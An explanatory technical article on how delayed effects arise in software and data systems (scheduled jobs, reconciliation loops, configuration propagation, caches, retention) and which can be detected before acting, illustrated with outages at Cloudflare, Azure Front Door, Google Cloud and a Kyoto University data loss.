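# Delayed effects in software and data systems: how they arise and which can be detected before acting

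## What is a delayed effect, and how can one be seen before it happens?

In software, a delayed effect is a consequence of an action that occurs after the system has reported the action as done. It may occur in the same system or another, seconds or months later. Delayed effects are a normal result of programs running on schedules, keeping copies of each other's data, and handing work to other programs to finish. They matter to anyone who changes a running system, because the system often reports success before the main consequences occur. By the time they do, whoever made the change may have moved on to something else.

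Removing a column from a database is a small example of a delayed effect. A database is a program that stores data, commonly in tables of rows and columns, and answers queries about it. Suppose that on 3 March an engineer decides that the column of bank codes in a company's employee table is obsolete, and drops it with a one-line command. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, dropping a column takes almost no time. In the test in Postgres Weekly's *Why Dropping a Column does not Reclaim Disk Space?*, adding a column's worth of data took almost 31 seconds, and dropping the column took about 20 milliseconds.

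By default, according to the manual page PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*, the database refuses to drop the column if other objects in the database, such as a saved query, depend on it. This check does not cover programs outside the database, so the command may succeed and the following may happen. Within minutes, a web server still running last week's code requests the bank codes, and the page for editing an employee's details stops working. That night, an export job sends the company's accountants the table with one field fewer than their import program requires. On 31 March, the payroll program cannot find the codes, and no salaries go out. Some weeks later, the last backup from before the drop reaches the end of its storage period and is deleted, along with the only remaining copy of the codes.

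### Acknowledgement, completion and notice

"Done" can refer to three moments. Acknowledgement is when the system replies that it has accepted an action. Completion is when the action has had its full intended effect. Notice is when a person learns of a consequence or a monitoring program detects it.

The engineer received an acknowledgement after 20 milliseconds, but completion took far longer, even inside the database. PostgreSQL hides a dropped column from queries, then gradually recovers the disk space as people update the existing rows. A row that nobody updates can keep its old value on disk indefinitely, unless someone forces a rewrite of the whole table. Notice of the payroll problem came four weeks later.

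Some systems signal that an effect may be delayed. HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, has a reply code 202, "Accepted", which means that the server has accepted a request but has not finished processing it. According to the standard, published by the RFC Editor, the request "might or might not eventually be acted upon". The code lets a server pass work to another process, perhaps one that runs once a day, without keeping the connection open. HTTP cannot send a second status code when the work ends, so under the standard, the server should point to a page where the client can check progress. Code 204 reports that the server has fulfilled the request, but this covers only the resource that the request addressed, not the copies and programs elsewhere that depend on it.

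An acknowledgement can also fail to arrive. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* distinguishes a definite error, after which the operation certainly did not happen, from an indefinite one, after which it may have happened or may happen later. A timeout is indefinite because the request may never have reached the server, may have taken effect without an acknowledgement, or may still be on its way and execute five minutes later. Someone who assumes that a timed-out payment failed and sends it again may pay twice.

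The usual terms for whether an error has been noticed come from research on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if it is present without one. Some latent errors never do any harm, because the program overwrites the faulty data before using it or never uses it at all. Others stay latent for a very long time, and there is no general limit on how long it can take to discover what an action did.

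### When, where and what triggers it

A delayed effect can be described by when it happens, where it happens, and what triggers it. The payroll failure happens on 31 March, in a program on another machine, and a clock triggers it. The recovery of disk space has no set date, happens inside the table itself, and is triggered by later updates to the rows. Knowing only one of these facts is of limited use. An engineer who knows that payroll reads the column, but not the pay date, cannot tell whether there are four weeks or four hours to fix the problem.

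The trigger of a delayed effect is the best guide to where the facts about it are recorded. The trigger may be a scheduled time, an update that is still spreading, an expiry, a read by another party, or a later unrelated change. If it is a scheduled time, someone has written down a schedule. If it is an expiry, the data has a date or an age limit attached. If it is another party's read, there may be no record until the read happens.

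A few terms help describe where delayed effects occur. A replica is a copy of a database on another machine, which protects the data if one machine fails and lets more users read at once. A cache keeps copies of recent answers so that programs don't have to fetch them again. It may reuse each copy for a set period, called the time to live (TTL). DNS, the system that translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of machines, depends on caches. A queue holds messages or tasks that one program adds and another removes at its own pace.

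Large services also divide into a control plane, which accepts and distributes settings, and a data plane, which uses those settings to do the work. A setting may take a while to reach the data plane after the control plane accepts it. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where the control plane creates and distributes rules and the data plane moves packets according to them. Launching a rented server is a control-plane job with many steps, including finding a physical machine with room, preparing storage and generating credentials. Once running, the server belongs to the data plane.

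An agent is the person or program that chooses and takes the action, such as an engineer or a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that software has connected to tools. The model makes a tool call by writing the name of a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text, which is often only an acknowledgement. Deliberation is the period before the call, when an agent can still reason, read and run read-only checks. A read-only check is a query that shows the state of a system without changing it, such as listing the jobs scheduled on a server.

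Seven mechanisms cause the delayed effects that agents commonly encounter. The delays below are order-of-magnitude estimates for typical installations, and local settings can change any of them.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | A clock | Seconds to a month |
| Configuration propagation | A spreading update | Seconds to minutes; hours or days if engineers release it in stages |
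| Caches and DNS | Expiry of a stored copy | Seconds to a day or two |
| Eventual consistency | A spreading update between replicas | Usually under a second, with no promised maximum |
| Queued and in-flight work | Another program's read of the queue, or a request's late arrival | Milliseconds to minutes; days behind a backlog |
| Retention and expiry | Data reaching a set age or date | Days to years |
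| Downstream consumers | Another party's read | Minutes to months |

Eventual consistency guarantees that all copies of the data will agree if writes stop, but not when. A downstream consumer is any job, service, model or person that uses data produced elsewhere. Some of the ranges are wide because people choose the interval. Citus Data's documentation for pg_cron, a scheduler that runs inside PostgreSQL, has examples that run every five seconds, every night, every Saturday, and at noon on the last day of each month. In other cases, some delays are much longer than the typical figure. Amazon describes copies of data in its DynamoDB database as "usually" agreeing within a second, which sets no upper limit. *What's Wrong with Amazon's DynamoDB Pricing?* quotes this description and criticises it as vague.

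A dormant fault is a defect already in place that causes no error until a later event activates it. Dormant faults have no separate row in the table because they can occur in any of the seven mechanisms. The defect may be in a job's instructions, a configuration file, a queued message or a retention rule. For example, most of pg_cron's settings, including the time zone for its timetable, take effect only after a restart of the database server. An engineer who enters the wrong time zone gets a success message and sees no change. If a colleague restarts the server three weeks later to install a security update, the nightly jobs move by several hours, even though the update has nothing to do with the timetable.

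A typical delay would mean little for such faults. Avižienis and colleagues note that how long a fault stays dormant varies considerably with the fault and with how heavily people use the system. They add that most development faults that remain in large, complex software depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and that engineers may find them very difficult to reproduce.

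### Why engineers accept delay

The most obvious reason to delay an effect is speed. A reply in the PostgreSQL mailing-list thread *"Soft-hitting" the 1600 column limit* explains that dropping a column is fast because the database changes one entry in its internal catalogue instead of rewriting the whole table. According to the manual, rebuilding a large table may take a significant amount of time and temporarily needs as much as double the disk space.

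PostgreSQL also lets users delay checking existing data against a new rule. When someone adds a rule that every row must satisfy, the database normally scans the whole table first, and other people's updates must wait. The NOT VALID option skips this scan, so the command can take effect immediately. The rule then applies to new and updated rows, but existing violations remain until someone corrects them and runs a separate validation command.

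Availability is a stronger reason for delay in systems with replicas. A database could hold back each acknowledgement until a majority of its machines had agreed, but then a machine cut off from that majority could not accept updates. According to Antithesis, an eventually consistent system can always read and update locally without waiting for the network, even when other machines have failed. It also has an advantage when nothing has failed, which is the great majority of the time. The article *dynamodb eventual consistency* points out that a system that allows reads from its secondary copies faces a trade-off between latency (the wait for an answer) and consistency for as long as it runs.

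Accepting a delay also costs the customer less. AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB* bills reads in blocks of 4 kilobytes, so an item of 10 kilobytes counts as three blocks. A consistent read of that item, which reflects every completed write, costs 3 units, while a read that may be slightly out of date costs 1.5. This price difference may overstate the difference in engineering cost. *What's Wrong with Amazon's DynamoDB Pricing?* expresses doubt that consistent reads double the load on Amazon's machines.

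Finally, some delays exist so that people can change their minds. A mail program that keeps deleted messages in a trash folder for thirty days works this way, and so do backups. In Vertica, a database for analysis, dropping a column physically purges the stored data. According to Vertica's *Dropping table columns*, only a backup made before the drop can restore the column. The drop can therefore be undone until the last of those backups expires. A retention rule, a standing instruction to delete data after a set age or date, often determines when that happens, so losing the ability to undo the drop is itself a delayed effect.

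### Four grades of detectability

How much an agent can learn during deliberation varies from one effect to the next, and four grades cover the range.

An effect is *readable now* if a read-only check before the action reveals its trigger and timing. For example, one of the pg_cron examples is a job that deletes all events more than a week old every Saturday at 3:30 am GMT. Suppose that on a Friday an agent corrects a hundred events misdated by a faulty clock, moving their dates back a month. The update succeeds, but the job deletes all hundred events the next morning. Checking the job schedule before the update would have shown the agent which events the job deletes and when it runs.

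An effect is *bounded by documentation* if its exact timing is unknown but someone has published the longest delay. For example, an online photo service may promise in its terms to erase every copy of a customer's photos within 90 days of the account being closed. The customer can't find out in advance which day the last copy will be erased, but can plan around the 90-day limit.

An effect is *held by others* if the only record of it is in systems the agent cannot read. For example, an office worker renames a heading in a shared spreadsheet, and a supplier's program that downloads the sheet on the first of each month stops working at the next download. The exact date was already set on the supplier's computer, which the worker could not read.

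An effect is *not determinable in advance* if it depends on a later event or an unknown fault, so that no check can reveal it beforehand. For example, when someone switches off backups on a laptop, the setting changes immediately, but the consequence comes only if the disk later fails.

These grades depend on the agent's permissions as much as on the mechanism. pg_cron shows ordinary users only their own jobs. If a database administrator set up the Saturday deletion, the administrator can list it immediately, but an agent with a separate login will not see it in the list, even if the agent has every right to change the events. The deletion is therefore "readable now" for the administrator and "held by others" for the agent, and nothing in the agent's list shows that a job is missing.

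HTTP deliberately allows the same ambiguity. A server that refuses a request can reply 403, "Forbidden", but the standard also lets it reply 404, "Not Found", to hide that the resource exists. An empty result is therefore weak evidence of absence unless the agent knows what its permissions allow it to see. More permissions would not help the laptop's owner, because the date of a disk failure is not recorded anywhere. Permission to read the timetable would have saved the hundred events, and it gives less access than permission to rewrite the table, which the agent already had.

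## Which scheduled jobs will act on the change later?

A scheduled job is a command that a program runs automatically at set times. It uses whatever data, files and settings exist when it starts, so a change made at noon may have its main effect at 3 am. To detect such effects in advance, an agent has to find the schedule, read it correctly and know what the job depends on.

### How cron decides when to run a job

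Cron, the traditional scheduler on Linux and similar systems, is a daemon, a program that runs permanently in the background. According to the manual page for Debian's version, *cron.8* (Vixie, 2010), cron wakes every minute, examines its tables of jobs, called crontabs, and runs each command that is due. It also checks every minute whether anyone has edited the crontabs, so a new schedule takes effect without a restart.

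Each line of a crontab has five time fields (minute, hour, day of the month, month, and day of the week) followed by a command. An asterisk stands for every value, so a line starting `30 2 * * *` runs its command at 2:30 every morning.

According to Debian's *crontab(5)*, when a line restricts both the day of the month and the day of the week, the command runs if either matches. A line starting `0 3 13 * 5` therefore runs its job at 3 am on the 13th of every month and at 3 am every Friday, though it can easily be misread as 3 am on Friday the 13th. The year 2026 has 52 Fridays and twelve 13ths, three of which are Fridays, so the job runs 61 times instead of three. To run it only on Friday the 13th, an engineer can restrict the day of the month and test for Friday in the command, as in `0 3 13 * * test $(date +\%u) -eq 5 && command`.

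Debian's cron makes an exception to this rule when a day field starts with an asterisk. It treats that field as unrestricted, so `0 0 */2 * sun` runs only on Sundays with odd dates. According to the manual, under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, the same line would run every Sunday and on every odd date. An agent therefore needs to know which version of cron will read the line.

A crontab entry can also have the keyword `@reboot` in place of a time. The command then runs each time the cron daemon starts, whatever the reason for the restart.

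### Time zones, missed runs and overlaps

A job set for 3 am may not run at 3 am in the agent's time zone. Debian's cron uses one time zone for all jobs. Setting the `TZ` variable in a crontab changes the time zone for the commands, but not when they start. In cronie, another version of cron, `CRON_TZ` does change the start time, according to Vixie's *crontab(5)* (2012). Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, calls its scheduled jobs CronJobs. According to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, a schedule with no stated time zone follows the local time of the control-plane program that manages it.

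Daylight saving time creates a further problem because 1:30 am does not occur on the day clocks go forward from 1 am to 2 am, and it occurs twice on the day they go back. Debian's cron runs the skipped jobs soon after the change and does not rerun jobs in the repeated hour. It does this only for jobs with a fixed time and for clock changes of less than three hours.

Cronie's documentation contradicts itself about how cron handles daylight saving changes. The *crontab(5)* page says that jobs in the missing hour do not run and jobs in the repeated hour run twice. Ubuntu's *crond* page, which covers the daemon, says that skipped jobs run immediately and that cron avoids running a job twice. The first statement may be left over from 1999, when a developer replying to the Red Hat bug report *cron skips jobs on first day of DST* added a similar warning to the manual. Engineers can avoid the uncertainty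 by scheduling important jobs outside those hours.

If a machine is off when a job is due, ordinary cron does not run the job later, but other schedulers can. On many Linux systems, systemd starts and supervises services, and can run them on timers. According to Arch Linux's *systemd.timer*, a calendar timer with the `Persistent` option stores the time of its last run on disk, and runs the job immediately if the machine was off when it was due. The option is off by default, but if it is on, starting a server after a week can trigger a clean-up that was due last Sunday.

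Kubernetes can also run a missed job at an unexpected time. Suppose an engineer suspends a nightly clean-up job while moving some data, then resumes it at 11 am the next day. Unless the job has a deadline for late starts, Kubernetes counts the suspended run as missed and starts it immediately, during working hours.

Kubernetes stops this catching up if a CronJob has missed more than 100 runs. It then logs an error and does not start the job. In the documentation's example, a job is due every minute and the controller that starts it is down from 8:29 to 10:21. With no deadline set, the job does not start when the controller returns. With a deadline of 200 seconds, the controller counts only the three runs missed in the last 200 seconds, and the job starts at 10:22.

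A job may also still be running when its next run is due. Suppose that an hourly export takes 50 minutes, and that an engineer adds several years of old records to the table, so that it now takes 70. The result depends on the scheduler:

- By default, Kubernetes starts a second export alongside the first, and the two may write to the same file.
- Under its `Forbid` setting, Kubernetes skips a run that falls due while another is in progress, though it may start one afterwards.
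- Under its `Replace` setting, Kubernetes stops the old run and starts a new one. An export that always takes 70 minutes would never finish.
- systemd never runs two copies of the same service, but by default it starts the export again as soon as the previous run ends.

NetBSD's cron has an option that allows only one instance of a command to run at a time. According to the Kubernetes documentation, Kubernetes schedules jobs approximately and may occasionally create two jobs for one scheduled time, or none. The documentation therefore recommends making jobs idempotent, so that running them twice has the same result as running them once.

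### Reconciliation loops

A reconciliation loop repeatedly compares a system's actual state with a record of its desired state and corrects any difference. In Kubernetes, such a loop is called a controller. *Cron jobs*, an older copy of the Kubernetes documentation, defines a controller as a loop that watches the state of the cluster and tries to move it towards the desired state. The CronJob controller checks every 10 seconds.

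These loops can undo a manual change. Suppose the record specifies three copies of a web server, and an engineer stops one to free memory. The command succeeds, but a controller soon starts a replacement. To run fewer copies, the engineer should have changed the number in the record. A slower loop can cause more confusion. If a program restores a server's standard settings every half hour, an engineer can change a setting by hand, see that it works, and go home before the program reverses the change.

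A loop can also apply a change that someone has only half made. Suppose an engineer edits the record to point a service at a new database, intending to copy the data across before applying the change. If a loop reads the record before the engineer has copied the data, it will switch the service to an empty database.

The agent can detect both effects before acting if it can see the record and how often the loop runs. The most useful check before a manual change is whether anything manages the object. In Kubernetes, an object's description often lists its owner, and the agent can then read the owner's desired state.

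### Creating a job, or changing what a job relies on

When an agent creates or edits a job, the change is visible in the schedule or the job's definition but may not take effect immediately. Changes to a Kubernetes CronJob apply only to runs that start afterwards. Cronie may not detect an edit to a crontab that it reads through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) until someone signals it to reload. Cronie can test a crontab's syntax before installing it, but a job with correct syntax may still not do what its author intended.

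An incident at Cloudflare on 20 February 2026 began with a new recurring job. Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies, some of which bring their own blocks of addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Staff had been removing prefixes by hand when customers asked. Engineers automated this with a job that requested a list of prefixes awaiting deletion and then deleted them (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

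The request included the parameter `pending_delete` without a value. The server applied the filter only if the value was not empty, so it returned all the customer prefixes, and the task began deleting them. Engineers had merged the code on 5 February, and its release finished at 17:46 UTC on 20 February. The task first ran ten minutes later. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of its 4,306 customer prefixes.

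Some customers could restore their own prefixes through Cloudflare's website from 19:19. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers finished restoring those settings at 23:03. The incident lasted 5 hours and 7 minutes according to the post's timeline, but 6 hours and 7 minutes according to its summary. Laravel (2026), a Cloudflare customer that hosts web applications, reported about 3 hours and 15 minutes of disruption. It tried to restore its prefixes itself, but they were locked.

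Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not whether the task could change customers' data without any input from them. Its test data was also inadequate. However, the faulty request was read-only, so engineers could have sent it to the live system before the release and counted the results. They would probably have seen that it returned every customer prefix.

The other kind of change doesn't appear in the schedule because it affects something the job relies on, such as a file path, a password, a table or an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts). For example, cron sets `$HOME` to the home directory given in the system's list of accounts, and a crontab may contain a command such as `$HOME/bin/daily.job`. If an administrator changes the user's home directory without moving the script, the next run fails even though the crontab hasn't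 changed.

The failure can also be hard to notice. Debian's cron normally emails a command's output to the crontab's owner, but sends nothing if the `MAILTO` setting is blank. By default, its log records only that each job started, so the entry for a failed job looks normal.

To find such dependencies, an agent can search the scheduled commands and the scripts they run for the name of whatever it is about to change. The search can miss a name that a script assembles from parts while running. The agent also needs permission to read both the schedule and the scripts.

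In December 2021, Kyoto University lost research data because Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) changed a script while it was running. The backup program HPE supplied for the university's supercomputer included a command to delete log files more than ten days old. In a letter of apology, quoted in translation in The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer*, HPE said it had improved the script and renamed a variable in the deletion command. It then installed the new version over the old one during a run.

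Bash, the program that runs such scripts, reads them as it goes, so it switched to the new version partway through. The variables that the new commands needed had no values, so the deletion command removed old files from `/LARGE0`, where researchers kept their data, instead of from the log directory.

According to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), the deletions lasted over 43 hours, from 17:32 on 14 December to 12:43 on 16 December. About 34 million files were lost, roughly 77 terabytes, belonging to 14 research groups. The university could not restore the files of four groups from backups. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reported that about 28 terabytes had no backup.

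Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* explains that the backups periodically synchronised one disk with another, which copied deletions too. According to a translated statement in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021), files could not be recovered if a backup had run after they disappeared. The university replaced the faulty part of the program with a method that does not delete anything, and arranged to keep deleted files for about a week.

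A list of running processes would have shown HPE's engineers that the script was in use. But they would also have needed to know how Bash reads a script, and according to the letter, they were unaware of this side effect. They could have avoided it on Linux by saving the new version as a separate file and renaming it over the old one, because Bash would have kept reading the original.

### Where to find schedules

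Schedules are spread across many systems, and each has its own read-only check. The products named in the table are common examples. A workflow orchestrator runs multi-step data jobs in order, and a continuous integration (CI) system builds and tests code.

| Place | Read-only check | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| User crontabs | `crontab -l` | The user's own account, or root (full administrator) access for other users' |
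| System crontabs | Read `/etc/crontab`, `/etc/cron.d` and directories such as `/etc/cron.daily` | Usually any account on the machine |
| systemd timers | `systemctl list-timers --all` | Usually any account for system timers; a user's own timers need a separate check from that account |
| Kubernetes CronJobs | `kubectl get cronjobs --all-namespaces` | Permission to list CronJobs across the whole cluster |
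| Database schedulers (pg_cron) | `SELECT * FROM cron.job` | Ordinary users see their own jobs; an administrator can see all |
| Workflow orchestrators (Airflow) | `airflow dags list`, or the web interface | Access to the server, or permission to view each workflow |
| CI systems (GitHub Actions) | Look for `schedule` in the files under `.github/workflows` | Read access to every relevant repository |
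| Cloud schedulers (Amazon EventBridge Scheduler) | `aws scheduler list-schedules` | Permission to list schedules in each account; repeat for each region |

Even an agent with all these permissions may not get a complete list. Each check covers only one machine, cluster, database or account, so the agent has to know that the others exist. Some programs also schedule jobs internally. Cloudflare's clean-up task was part of a release of the company's own address-management software, so a list of crontabs would probably not have included it. These checks would also miss a job on another organisation's computer, such as the supplier's monthly download.

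The lists can also include jobs that never run. Debian's cron normally ignores any file in `/etc/cron.d` with a dot in its name, so renaming `backup` to `backup.old` disables the jobs in it. With cronie, a group of machines can share one directory of user crontabs while only one named machine runs them. An agent on another machine in the group could read the crontabs and wrongly conclude that their jobs run there.

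Watching which jobs actually run avoids some of these problems, but a week of watching could easily miss a monthly job such as payroll.

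## How does a configuration change spread, and why can it fail after passing every check?

A configuration change alters the settings that a system's programs follow. Unlike a scheduled job, it usually has no start time that an agent can look up, because it starts to spread soon after the control plane accepts it. The change may have to reach thousands of servers. Engineers commonly release it to a few first and check that these still work before continuing. This catches many bad changes, but it misses faults that do no visible harm during the checks.

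### From the control plane to the servers

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for hundreds of thousands of customers at more than 200 sites around the world, called edge sites, and passes it on to the customers' own servers. It failed twice in October 2025, and Microsoft's engineers later described in detail how it distributes settings. According to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, a customer's change went through these steps at the time:

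1. The control plane accepts the change, such as a new routing rule, and translates it into metadata that the data plane can use.
2. A protection system called ConfigShield releases the metadata in stages, first to a small test group known as the canary, then to larger and larger groups of sites. Between stages there is a health gate. The release continues only if error rates and response times stay within strict limits, both at the current stage and at earlier ones.
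3. On each server, a master process loads the new settings and passes them to worker processes, which handle the customers' traffic. Workers apply the new settings to new requests and finish older requests under the old ones.
4. The server reports success to the release system.
5. The master process frees the memory that the old settings occupied. It does this asynchronously, meaning that the release does not wait for it to finish.
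6. When the release is complete, the system saves the new configuration as the "last known good" copy, which it uses if it later has to undo a bad change.

How long the stages last depends on the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Release before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Front Door's own software | About two to three weeks |
| Shared security data, such as signatures of known attacks | Daily updates in several stages, with more than 12 hours of waiting |
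| A customer's settings | About 5 to 10 minutes to reach every site |

Customers want their own changes to take effect quickly. A shop under attack, for example, can't wait two weeks to block the attacker's address. Tiwari and colleagues describe 5 to 10 minutes as the normal time in the industry for such changes to take effect. But when a release reaches the whole world in ten minutes, a fault has only a minute or two to appear at each stage. Both October outages began with customers' settings.

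### 9 October: a clean-up that bypassed the checks

Boltrics (2025), a software company affected by the outage, republished Microsoft's preliminary review. According to the review, Microsoft had been moving some customers to a newer version of the control plane. On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a defect in that version, and the control plane produced metadata that the data plane could not handle. The protection system stopped the metadata from spreading, and engineers switched the new version off. At that point, no customer had noticed anything.

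The engineers then had to remove the leftover metadata, and they did so by hand in a way that bypassed the protection system. The metadata spread beyond the canary sites, and master processes crashed while loading it. A timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) shows that the clean-up started at 07:30 UTC and first affected customers at 07:50. Monitoring detected the loss of capacity at 08:13, and the disruption peaked at 09:15. At worst, about 6% of requests failed in Europe and 16 or 17% in Africa. The remaining sites took over the traffic and slowed under the load, and response times did not return to normal until 16:00.

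The engineers could have detected much of this before the clean-up. They knew that the metadata was faulty, because the protection system had blocked it, and they could have checked whether their clean-up would pass through the same system. They may also have known about the defect that made the servers crash. The timeline calls it a "previously identified" bug, although according to the preliminary review, engineers identified it at 09:04, during the outage. Microsoft has since changed its procedures and tools so that clean-ups go through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

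### 29 October: a crash after the last check

Three weeks later, two versions of the control plane handled a different sequence of changes and again produced incompatible metadata. This time nobody bypassed the protection system. Each server loaded the metadata, applied it, served traffic with it and reported success, so the release passed through every stage and reached servers worldwide.

The fault was in the fifth step, which frees memory. A program that shares data between processes can count how many processes still use each piece and free its memory when the count reaches zero. Front Door's counting code had a bug that the new metadata exposed. The clean-up ran asynchronously, so the master processes began to crash only after the health gate checks had finished.

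By then, the system had also saved the faulty configuration as "last known good". The label meant only that a release had finished and passed its checks, so a rollback to the newest copy would have restored the fault. Microsoft has since added a one-click way to return to any earlier copy.

InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* describes a nearly nine-hour disruption that also affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and Azure's own administration website. Engineers moved that website off Front Door at 17:26 UTC so that administrators could use it again, blocked all further configuration changes at 17:30, and began deploying the last known good configuration at 17:40. They declared the outage over at 00:05 the next day.

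Recovery took so long partly because each server had lost its translated copies of customers' settings. Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Azure Front Door* that servers can normally restart from these saved copies in about an hour. During the outage, a second dormant fault, in recovery code that runs only after a crash, invalidated the copies. Servers had to fetch and translate hundreds of thousands of customers' settings again, which took about 4.5 hours.

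Microsoft has given different explanations for why the checks failed. In its first review, as quoted by InfoQ, it blamed a software defect that let deployments "bypass safety validations". According to its December account, the metadata passed those validations. The December account is more convincing because it identifies the step that crashed and is consistent with the main repair. If it is correct, the checks worked as designed but measured the servers' health too early.

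### What the repairs changed

Microsoft made servers process new settings synchronously, so each server now finishes all the work, including the clean-up, before the release continues. According to the December account, every fault caused by incompatible metadata can now be detected within 10 seconds at each stage. Engineers also added stages and lengthened the waits between them.

Another safeguard, Food Taster, is a separate process on every server that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the master process never receives the settings. In a January 2026 drill, engineers released deliberately faulty settings. Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system stopped the update within about 5 seconds without affecting customers. The drill is good evidence that Food Taster catches faults that appear while a server loads its settings. It is weaker evidence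 that Food Taster catches faults that appear only when a worker applies the settings to an unusual request, because Food Taster never receives such requests.

The repairs made after the outages slowed ordinary changes, so that a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach every site. By March 2026 Microsoft had reduced this to about 20 minutes and expected to reach about 15 by the end of April. Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gives a limit of 20 minutes for a single change and about 40 for changes made back to back. The FAQ for Azure in China gives 15 and 30 minutes, which may not apply elsewhere. An agent that remembers the figure from before October 2025 could easily conclude after 15 minutes that a change had failed when it was still spreading.

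The limit for back-to-back changes matters most when someone has made a mistake. Suppose an engineer submits a wrong routing rule at 12:00 and a correction at 12:05. Front Door queues the correction until the first change has finished, so the wrong rule may reach every site by 12:20, and some sites may keep it until 12:40. Checking the rule for five more minutes before submitting it would have taken less time.

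Some settings take longer. A security certificate that the customer supplies can take up to an hour to reach every site. For certificates that Microsoft manages, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum gave a limit of 72 hours after the certificate is issued. The moderator was replying to a customer whose certificate was marked "deployed" but had not reached edge sites. None of these limits includes the time that browsers and DNS caches keep using old answers.

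### When a health check gives the wrong answer

A health gate depends on accurate measurements of server health. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 30 September 2026 in which a check reported servers as healthy too soon. The outage involved gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Azure. Engineers had temporarily restricted operating-system updates for a group of gateways. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short period, and the restarting gateways all requested their settings from the control plane. The control plane could not keep up because an earlier change had made it slower to process these requests.

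Gateways work in redundant sets, so one can carry the traffic while another restarts. The check marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its settings, and the update moved on to the next gateway in the set. Some customers lost their connection because neither gateway had its settings. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the gateways fell back on the last known good settings stored on their own disks and reconnected. These copies were intact, unlike those at Front Door, which had been overwritten with a faulty version.

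An engineer with access could have looked up when the restriction would lapse and how many updates it was holding back. The effect of the slower processing would have been harder to predict, because it depended on how many gateways restarted at once. Microsoft plans to resume paused updates in stages in future.

A check can also fail servers that could still do their work. A day earlier, on 29 September, a routine deployment in Azure's Sweden Central region cleared an internal service's caches during busy hours. Within about 20 minutes, requests to a service behind it had risen to roughly 20 times their normal level. That service ran out of network connections and could not reach its database, which was healthy. Its health check required a database connection, so the system kept restarting the servers, which left fewer to handle the load. Recovery began at 15:40 UTC, more than five hours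 after the first failures, when engineers removed the database requirement from the check.

### Faults that wait for a later change

The faulty clean-up code at Front Door ran within minutes of the release. Other faults stay dormant for weeks because nothing uses the faulty code or setting. Until something does, a staged release won't reveal the fault, however long the release takes.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began with a feature that Google had added on 29 May to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's limits. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report in full. The new code went out region by region. It could not handle missing values, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet, so every region passed without running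 the faulty lines.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google copied this policy data to all regions within seconds because usage limits have to apply globally. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region, then restarted and crashed again. Google had released the code slowly, but that gave no protection because the data that activated it reached every region almost at once.

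Engineers began investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The new code came with an emergency switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, all the restarting copies of Service Control read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Full recovery in one of these regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

A feature flag keeps new code switched off after its release, so that engineers can turn it on for a few projects at a time. According to Google's report, a flag would have prevented the outage. That is plausible if someone had also supplied a policy that triggered the faulty lines during the test. Without one, those lines would not have run even with the flag on.

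The fault behind an outage at Cloudflare a month later lay dormant for longer. Cloudflare runs a free DNS resolver, a server that looks up domain names for people's computers, at the address 1.1.1.1. For each service, the company keeps a list of the data centres that should announce the service's addresses to the rest of the internet. On 6 June, engineers prepared this list for a new service not yet in use and accidentally included the resolver's addresses among the new service's addresses. According to Cloudflare (2025), the mistake changed nothing in the live network, so no alerts fired.

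On 14 July, 38 days later, engineers attached an offline test location to the same unused service. The change should have affected no one, but it caused Cloudflare's systems to recalculate routes worldwide, and they now treated the resolver as part of that service. The list of places announcing the resolver's addresses shrank from every data centre to one that was offline. The resolver was unreachable for 62 minutes, and for many of its users almost nothing on the internet worked.

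Several engineers had reviewed the release, but the older of Cloudflare's two address systems could not release changes in stages. Staging would probably have limited the damage on 14 July, although it would not have revealed the error on 6 June, because the error did no damage that day.

Reverting the configuration did not immediately undo the effects fully either. When engineers reverted it at 22:20 UTC, traffic quickly returned to about 77% of its earlier level, but around 23% of the edge servers had already automatically removed the resolver's addresses from their own settings. Restoring these normally takes several hours, because Cloudflare deliberately updates servers gradually. Engineers tested the fix in a few locations and then sped up the process, which finished at 22:54.

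Researchers call dormant faults in settings latent configuration errors. A typical example is a wrong path to a backup disk, which the program uses only if the main disk fails. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu et al., 2016) examined settings that affect the reliability and availability of widely used server software. Depending on the program, 14.0% to 93.2% of these settings had no special code to check them at start-up. The paper also introduced PCheck, a tool that analyses a program's source code and generates early checks that imitate how the program will later use each setting. These checks detected more than 75% of the real errors in the paper's tests.

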